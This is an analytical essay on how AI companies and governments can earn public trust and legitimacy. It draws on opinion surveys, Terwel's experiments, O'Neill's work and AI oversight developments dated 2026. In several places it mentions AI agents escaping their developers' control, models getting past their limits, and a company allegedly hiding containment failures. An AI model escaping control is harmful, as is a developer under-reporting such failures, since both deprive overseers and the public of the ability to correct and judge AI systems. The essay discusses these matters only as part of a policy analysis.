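Low trust in both companies and governments extends beyond the United States. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025) reviews surveys mainly from North America and Europe. It finds general support for regulating AI, but often only low to middling trust in technology companies or governments to manage it well.

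Kiss and Rosa-García (2025), in *Democracy and AI Acceptance*, compared 47 countries using surveys of more than 48,000 people from late 2024 and early 2025. People in more democratic countries accepted AI less and thought it less trustworthy. After controlling for income, education, knowledge of AI and other differences, they found that a country five points higher on a ten-point democracy index scored about 0.2 to 0.3 points lower on seven-point scales of these attitudes.

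One of their suggestions is that people who live with opaque government get used to unexplained decisions and so object less to opaque machines. They also describe a survey by Pham and colleagues of 4,004 people in eight European countries. Respondents in flawed democracies trusted government bodies more than respondents in full democracies did, and were more positive about AI.

We would expect this if trust in government makes people comfortable with AI. But trust in government should then also have raised trust in AI products, and Pham and colleagues found no difference in that. Comparisons between countries are also weak evidence about individuals, because the people who trust the government may not be the ones who like AI.

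Evidence from Asia is more direct. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* cites research in Singapore that linked acceptance of autonomous AI systems to trust in the government to regulate them. *Beyond Risk Reduction* suggests a similar explanation for Chinese respondents who saw risks in AI but accepted it anyway. In both countries, people may need less trust in companies to accept AI because they expect the government to control it.

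### Tests behind closed doors

The American public has two very different arrangements for overseeing AI to judge. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that gives the federal government access to top AI models up to 30 days before release, as the legal publication Lawfare explains in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). A poll question from the AI Policy Institute (2026) describes government experts testing models for national security risks, such as the ability to help with cyberattacks or bioweapons.

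*Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (The Information, 2026) reported in early November that officials would not disclose details of the framework. The public therefore has almost no evidence for judging the testers' competence. A model's on-time release could mean that the experts examined it thoroughly and found it safe, or that they missed something.

Officials have good reasons to keep some details secret, since a description of how a model helped to design a weapon could be dangerous. But publishing how many models they had tested, and how many they had asked companies to delay, would not help an attacker. If officials withhold even these numbers, people may suspect that the officials' values differ from their own.

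Without a visible record, people can judge the framework only by who runs it, and many Americans will judge it by their opinion of Trump. They might also consider how officials treat the industry, but the evidence on that is mixed. According to Lawfare, the Commerce Department used export controls on 12 June to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. This suggests the government is willing to confront a powerful company. Yet Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026) reports that Trump and technology executives agreed at a White House lunch in late September that the industry would police itself through voluntary measures, including third-party safety assessments.

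A week after the withdrawal of Anthropic's models, Verasight asked people whether they trusted the government or Anthropic more to determine whether a model was safe. In response, 30% chose the government and 14% chose Anthropic, but most (56%) said they were not familiar enough with the situation to have an opinion.

### Audits in Illinois

The law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, the companies that build the most advanced AI models. Illinois adopted the law in July 2026, and the audits start in 2028.

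Audits could help the public better judge a company's competence, especially its skill at controlling AI. People can infer little about a developer's safety from years without a catastrophe, but an auditor can examine how the company handles more frequent events, such as how quickly staff respond to alerts from a monitoring tool. If enough of the results are made public, people could base their confidence on a record built over several years.

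An audit can also provide evidence of integrity. An auditor with access to internal records could check California's allegation that OpenAI kept most of its containment failures from the public, so outsiders would not have to rely on either side's account.

But people also need a reason to trust the auditors. If an AI company chooses and pays its own auditor, a sceptic may wonder whether the auditor would risk losing a customer over a bad report. A firm with no ties to the industry might be more willing to report problems but lack the expertise to test the most advanced models, since many of the people who understand them best work for the companies that build them. Publishing some failed audits would help with both doubts, because a failed audit is evidence that the auditor can find problems and is willing to report them.

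Until 2028, there will be no audits to show whether Illinois's AI law works. People can examine the law's design, but otherwise they have to decide whether they believe its future enforcers are on their side.

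## What the evidence implies for AI companies and governments seeking legitimacy

An AI company or government that makes decisions about AI on everybody's behalf needs people to accept its right to do so. "Legitimacy" can mean that people believe an organisation's authority is rightful, which a pollster can measure, or that its authority really is rightful, which is a moral and political question that polls cannot answer. A company could convince the public of its legitimacy by hiding its accidents, and a regulator that applies a fair law could lose its reputation because of a smear campaign.

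Legitimacy is different from trust. A voter may distrust a government and still think it has the right to govern because it won a fair election. A man may have complete and well-founded trust in an AI laboratory's staff but deny that they have any right to run an experiment that could endanger him, because nobody asked for his consent.

### Trust in those who deserve it

The philosopher Onora O'Neill, in *What makes a Good Auditor?*, similarly distinguishes trust, which people give, from trustworthiness, which is whether the other party deserves it. Polls measure trust, but someone deciding whether to hand over her savings needs to know about trustworthiness. O'Neill's examples of mistakes are the investors who trusted Bernard Madoff, who ran a huge fraud, and some parents who distrusted the MMR vaccine and exposed their children to measles. In *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*,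 she concludes that "more trust is not an intelligent aim". She would rather people trusted the trustworthy more and everyone else less.

Suppose three AI companies deserve scores of 8, 5 and 2 out of 10 for how well they control their systems, but the public doesn't know this and gives each a 6. If people then learn the true scores from an inspector's report, average trust falls from 6 to 5. They would now know which company to avoid, even though a public relations department would consider the report a disaster.

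Most experiments on how to win trust measure only how much people trust an organisation. They can show whether a strategy works for the organisation that uses it, but not whether it helps people trust the organisations that are trustworthy.

### Declaring values

If people trust those who share their values, an organisation might win trust by stating its own. AI companies do this in mission statements and published rules for their models. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (2026) presents the October revision of the company's rules, which now follow five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

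People already have ideas about an organisation's motives. Terwel asked 264 Dutch people about real organisations involved in carbon storage. On a seven-point scale, they trusted environmental groups more than industrial organisations (5.02 and 4.27), but rated the two about equally competent (4.67 and 4.65). They thought the environmental groups acted mainly for the public and the industrial organisations mainly for themselves. This difference in perceived motives statistically accounted for the gap in trust. The respondents had answered advertisements, so they may not have been typical of the Dutch public.

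Terwel then ran an experiment with 78 students to test whether industry could win trust by giving more public-spirited reasons. The students read an argument for carbon storage from either environmental groups or industrial organisations. The argument was either that the new power plants would cause less acidification or that storage would help Dutch exports. Other students had found the two arguments equally credible in a pilot study.

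Students' trust in an organisation averaged 4.12 when its argument matched the motive they expected, as when industry talked about exports, and 3.55 when it did not. This difference just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The difference in perceived honesty was clearer (4.13 versus 3.45), and it explained the effect on trust. Students seem to have suspected that an industrial organisation that talked about the environment was hiding its real reason.

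A further experiment, with 51 students, looked only at industrial organisations. Each student read two arguments.

| Industry's arguments | Trust | Perceived honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Both environmental | 2.84 | 2.92 |
| Both economic | 3.84 | 4.29 |
| One of each | 4.10 | 4.00 |

Industry could therefore mention the public benefit without losing trust if it also admitted its own interest. But even the best result was only about the middle of the scale. Since every student read some argument, the experiment cannot show whether admitting self-interest raised trust or only kept it from falling.

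Terwel applies this to a 1995 dispute over Shell's plan to sink the Brent Spar, an old oil storage structure, in the deep sea. Shell told the public that the environmental risk was negligible. Greenpeace said Shell was choosing the cheap option, and the public sided with Greenpeace, although Terwel thinks sinking was probably the better choice. He thinks more people would have accepted Shell's position if the company had also admitted that sinking the structure would save money.

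An AI company that talks only about curing diseases and helping humanity is in much the same position as the industrial organisations that talked only about the environment. None of the five values in the Model Spec concerns OpenAI's revenue, which many readers will assume matters to the company. OpenAI might seem more honest if it explained where its commercial interests conflict with safety and how it handles those conflicts. This depends on what people expect, though, and someone who thinks of an AI laboratory as a research institute might trust it less after hearing about its sales targets.

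Candour of this kind is also easy to fake. A company could win some trust by admitting that it wants to make money, then go on cutting corners. *Beyond Abstract Compliance* (Amugongo, Asino and Bidwell, 2026) discusses a related problem, "ethics washing", in which organisations use ethical principles to claim legitimacy without really changing what they do.

Detailed rules are harder to fake than a mission statement because outsiders can check whether a model follows them. If a company publishes a rule that its chatbot will not flatter users, a journalist can test this in an afternoon. The company therefore takes a risk by publishing such rules, since every violation may look like a broken promise.

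### Showing performance

A second strategy is to build people's confidence by giving them evidence of good performance, such as test results, incident reports and audits. In the experiment by Twyman and colleagues, students relied more on the adviser with the better record, though less than they should have.

An AI company's most impressive results are usually about its skill at building AI. These results can frighten people as well as reassure them, because a more capable system could do more damage. Worried people would learn more from how often the company's models have got past their limits and how quickly staff noticed.

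Publishing a safety record can reduce trust in a company because the record consists largely of failures. Suppose two companies each lose control of ten AI agents in a year, and one reports all ten cases while the other reports three. A reader who only counts the reports will trust the company that hid seven cases more. The honest company can avoid this disadvantage only if someone checks both companies' figures.

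In *The Social Amplification of Risk Framework*, Bearth and Siegrist (2022) write that risk researchers agree a lack of transparency reduces trust. But they found little evidence that openness about scientific uncertainty increases trust. They also cite research in which people who heard about the risks of nanotechnology came to trust the industry's leaders less. A company that starts to publish its failures should therefore expect to lose some trust at first. If it hides them and the public finds out, it also risks an integrity violation, which is probably worse.

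The evidence must also be useful to non-experts. O'Neill points out that official reports are often too dense for the public, while simple summaries can mislead. School league tables that count exam passes, for example, treat all subjects as equally hard. AI companies face the same choice. Hardly anyone will read a 200-page safety report, but a headline that a model refuses 99% of dangerous requests treats them all as equally dangerous, when the other 1% could be requests for jokes about shoplifting or for instructions on making a virus.

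Measuring performance can also make it worse. In her Reith Lecture *Without Trust We Cannot Stand*, O'Neill (2002) observes that schools have a reason to choose an easier exam even if the course is worse. If the public judged AI laboratories by their number of incidents, managers would have a reason to define an incident narrowly, and engineers might hesitate to report one.

There is no good evidence yet that audits restore trust in AI companies, and the first audits under the Illinois law are still more than a year away. O'Neill worries that institutions in Britain became much more accountable over several decades while people reported less and less trust in them, but this trend is weak evidence that audits fail. Bearth and Siegrist doubt that there has been a general decline in trust. In a 2017 European survey, trust in the national government was stable or rising in most countries, and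 American surveys found stable confidence in scientists. O'Neill also doubts what people tell pollsters, since many who say they distrust an institution continue to rely on it.

### Giving people a say

People may also trust an organisation more if it listens before it decides. Terwel found an effect even among people who had no hope of influencing the decision. In his first experiment on this question, 40 students read about a board advising the Dutch government on carbon storage. They read either that the board had heard from both environmental groups and industrial organisations or that it had heard from neither.

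Students trusted the board more if it had listened (4.71 versus 3.82 on a seven-point scale) and were more willing to accept its advice (5.62 versus 4.61). It made no difference whether the board recommended carbon storage or opposed it. The students had no say in either case, so they must have taken its willingness to listen as a sign of what kind of board it was.

In a second experiment, 80 students read about a board that had heard from environmental groups, industry, or both. Trust averaged 4.55 if it had heard from both, 3.72 if it had heard only from environmental groups, and 3.52 if it had heard only from industry. People trust environmental groups more than industry, but hearing only from those groups still earned the board less trust than hearing from both. A government that meets only technology executives, or only their critics, before writing its AI rules should therefore expect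 distrust.

In the third experiment, some of the 83 students first read about carbon storage, and the others read about the Dutch climate. They then learned whether the board would survey a sample of the general public in addition to environmental groups and industry. The table shows their average trust in the board.

| What students read first | Public consulted | Public not consulted |
|---|---|---|
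| Carbon storage | 5.26 | 4.18 |
| The Dutch climate | 5.10 | 4.98 |

Leaving out the public reduced trust only among students who knew something about the subject. When the public was consulted, these students had barely more trust than students who knew little. If this carries over to AI, governments and companies that exclude the public will lose more trust as people learn more about the technology.

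These students had no strong views on carbon storage, and their opinion of it did not affect whether they accepted the board's advice. Earle and Siegrist (2008), in *On the Relation Between Trust and Fairness in Environmental Risk Management*, tested whether fair procedures still work when people care deeply about the outcome. They sent questionnaires to households and received 525 usable replies from Washington State and 759 from German-speaking Switzerland. Each questionnaire described how officials had made a decision and what they had decided. Officials relied on experts in both procedures, but in the fairer one they also invited the public to take part.

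For medical X-rays, which mattered little to most Americans, the fairer procedure raised trust from 3.72 to 3.95 on a five-point scale. For the depletion of fish stocks and forests, which mattered much more, it had no reliable effect (2.84 and 2.92). Trust on that issue depended on the decision itself, averaging 3.18 if officials had tightened controls and 2.61 if they had loosened them. In the Swiss questionnaires, which were about genetically modified food, respondents thought the open procedure was fairer but did not trust the officials more because of it.

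Earle and Siegrist concluded that fair procedures may fail in the disputes where people most need them. But the two procedures they compared may have differed too little in fairness to affect trust on issues that people cared about. In a test, American students rated the fairer one only 0.56 points higher for fairness on a five-point scale, about 14% of the scale's length. In Terwel's first experiment, the difference was 1.65 points on a seven-point scale, or about 28%.

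A later study seems to contradict this conclusion. Siegrist, Connor and Keller (2012), in *Trust, Confidence, Procedural Fairness, Outcome Fairness, Moral Conviction*, examined whether Swiss people accepted field experiments with genetically modified crops. People who thought the procedure was fair were more likely to accept the experiments, and this link was stronger among those with strong moral convictions.

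However, the 2008 study varied the procedure, while the 2012 study measured how fair people thought it was. Someone who is appalled by modified crops may call any procedure that permits them unfair. The 2008 study supports this explanation, because on important issues respondents considered the same procedure less fair if it led to looser controls. If that is what happened in 2012, better consultation would not win over committed opponents. The field experiments were real, though, so people with strong convictions may have followed the procedure more closely than they would read a questionnaire.

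Evidence from outside the laboratory is more encouraging. *Losers' Consent in Changing Welfare States* surveyed the same people three times about their dealings with welfare institutions. Poor results damaged their trust in politics less if they felt they could have their say. But they were having their say about their own cases, which is quite different from knowing that a company has surveyed strangers.

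AI companies have experimented with public input but apparently haven't measured its effect on trust. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot, and Anthropic trained a model to follow the results. The published evaluation compared this model with one trained on the company's own rules, on measures such as bias, but did not test whether the exercise increased trust in Anthropic. A simple experiment could do so by comparing trust among people told nothing about the exercise, people told about it, and people also shown a rule the company had changed because of it.

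That third group matters because people may not value a consultation that changes nothing. Leiden Psychology Blog's *Perceptions of pseudovoice* calls such "pseudovoice" mostly ineffective and gives the example of Dutch referendums whose results the government could easily ignore. An AI company's request for comments on its rules could be similarly ineffective if the company keeps every decision for itself.

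Even having a vote may not be enough to make people feel heard. According to the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, 68% of people in its member countries think voting has at least a moderate influence on what government does. Yet only three in ten are confident that the political system gives people like them a say. Governments can at least point to an election, but the public has no vote on who runs an AI company.

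### Accepting outside constraint

The remaining strategy is to give someone else the power to catch and punish misconduct. Like Nakayachi's exchange of hostages, this commitment is riskier for an organisation that plans to misbehave, so unlike a statement, it can reveal the organisation's motives.

Suppose a voter thinks there is a 50% chance that a company puts safety first. If the company says it does, she learns almost nothing, since a reckless company would say the same. Now suppose 90% of companies that put safety first would agree to surprise inspections, but only 30% of other companies would. If the company agrees, her estimate should rise to 0.90 / (0.90 + 0.30) = 75%. If it refuses, her estimate should fall to 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.70) ≈ 13%.

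Accepting inspections reveals a company's motives to voters only if the company could have refused. When the law requires inspections, careful and reckless companies both accept them. In 2005, Nakayachi and Motoki Watabe tested this using descriptions of an organisation after a scandal. The organisation seemed more trustworthy if it volunteered for monitoring and penalties, but not if others forced it to accept them. An AI company that opposes a safety law until it passes therefore gives up most of the trust it could have gained by accepting the same rules early.

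Terwel thinks that actions, such as paying to plant trees, might convince people more than words do, but that people may see even these as an attempt to polish the organisation's image. He cites research which found that corporate charity improved opinions of a company only when people believed its motives were sincere. Inspections have an advantage over charity because they check directly for the misconduct people fear, whereas even a reckless company can easily afford to plant trees.

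A constraint is also worth little if the company can remove it later. In 2019 OpenAI, until then purely a non-profit, set up a company whose first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in. This was a costly promise to put its mission ahead of profit. In October 2025, after the attorneys general of California and Delaware had negotiated conditions, OpenAI replaced that structure with one that has no limit on returns. Its non-profit parent kept formal control, and the company may have had good reasons for the change. But anyone who had trusted OpenAI because of the limit learned that the company could remove it. The attorneys general had more lasting power over OpenAI because it could not dismiss them.

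Governments can bind themselves too. A government that tests AI models could give citizens the right to challenge an approval in court. A minister who hopes to approve a risky model for a friendly company would have reason to resist giving them that right.

Unlike the other strategies, a binding constraint can do good even if it doesn't increase public trust. An inspector who can stop a dangerous test protects people who have never heard of her. If she answers to an elected government, the company also no longer decides alone about risks to everyone else. That unilateral power is a large part of the objection to the company's authority, and honest statements and good test results don't address it.

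The right strategy also depends on why people object. Tang and colleagues distinguish three reasons people reject a risk: it frightens them, they distrust those in charge, or they think the arrangement is unfair. A clear explanation of the danger may help people who are frightened. People who distrust those in charge need to see competence, honesty and accountability, while those who think the arrangement is unfair want a say and a fairer division of the burdens. For example, an excellent safety audit will not change the minds of residents who oppose a data centre because it will raise their electricity bills.

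### When publics want different things

Winning trust by sharing people's values is hard when people disagree. The Swiss questionnaires in Earle and Siegrist's study show how one decision can affect different groups. The table gives average trust in the officials on a five-point scale.

| Respondents | Stricter controls on modified food | Looser controls |
|---|---|---|
| Issue matters more to them | 3.34 | 2.73 |
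| Issue matters less to them | 3.27 | 3.40 |

Stricter controls raised trust in the officials by 0.61 points among people who cared more about the issue and lowered it by 0.13 points among the rest, a drop small enough to be due to chance. Polls suggest that an American AI company might get a similar result from slowing down, since large majorities say they prefer safety to speed.

But the second group in this study was less interested in the issue, not strongly in favour of modified food. If two committed camps want opposite things, a signal that pleases one should offend the other about as much. Companies can avoid this for a while by keeping their values general, since hardly anyone objects to "harm minimisation" or "human agency". But those two values conflict when, for example, a healthy adult asks a chatbot to plan a ten-day fast. Some people will think the company reckless if the chatbot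 helps, and others will find the company patronising if it refuses. A rule specific enough to settle the case shows people what the company really values, which gives some of them a reason to distrust it.

An organisation can also try to follow public opinion as it changes. Bearth and Siegrist suggest that after the Fukushima accident, German politicians turned against nuclear power partly because they feared losing the public's trust. Some voters may have welcomed this as a sign that politicians were listening, but others could reasonably doubt the sincerity of values that change just before an election.

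Some disagreements can be resolved by letting people choose for themselves. For example, a company could let adults decide how cautious a chatbot should be about their own diets. It cannot do this for the release of a model that might help someone build a weapon, because everyone has to live with the same decision. People who lose that argument can't be reassured that whoever decided shares their values. Their best reason to accept the decision is that whoever made it had the right to, so an AI company can't rely on trust alone.

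### When distrust is right

Companies and officials often treat low trust as a fault in the public. Bearth and Siegrist call this the "trust deficit model" and reject it. The model assumes that someone already knows who deserves trust and that people who disagree need correcting. They also warn that a source who shares people's values may not be competent.

They would rather help people to be sceptical in a useful way. In one study they cite, people received simple guidelines for checking a news story, such as asking whether they recognised the organisation that posted it. The guidelines made them trust and share fake news less. Another reason for scepticism is that trust can make people careless. People who trust risk managers sometimes prepare less for disasters, and somebody who trusts an AI company completely may similarly stop checking what its chatbot tells her about her medication.

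Amugongo and colleagues describe research that presents mistrust of AI as a legitimate response to injustice. If the police in a man's neighbourhood have used surveillance cameras mainly against people like him, he has good reason to distrust a new facial recognition system, even if it passes every fairness test. Persuading him to trust it would help the police but might harm him.

Distrust can also be mistaken, as it was among parents who refused the MMR vaccine. O'Neill recommends judging particular claims and commitments by the evidence of honesty, competence and reliability behind them, instead of forming one attitude to a whole profession. By this standard, it is reasonable to distrust an AI company's safety claims when there is evidence against them, or when the company does not provide evidence that a trustworthy company easily could. For example, it is reasonable to distrust the safety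 claims of a company that refuses to tell anyone how often it has lost control of its models, even if the true number is zero.

A serious reply to this defence of distrust is that no system of control works without some trust. O'Neill argues that guarantees are always incomplete, because somebody has to check the auditors who check companies, and "at some point we just have to trust". In ECO Magazine's *Public Trust is Vital to Policy Creation*, the sociologist Vincent de Gooyert warns that effective climate policy is impossible without public trust, and gives carbon storage as an example.

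De Gooyert's claim would be too strong for AI. A fine can deter an AI company whether or not the public likes the regulator. But the regulator needs voters to support its budget and people to believe its warnings. For example, a warning that a popular AI model is leaking medical records protects only the people who take it seriously.

Regulation depends on people trusting someone in the chain of control, though not necessarily the company. People who distrust an AI developer can rely on its auditor, and if they distrust the auditor, they can rely on a court or newspaper that investigates it. If they trust none of these, they have no way to learn whether a company is safe or dangerous, because either finding would come from the same sources.
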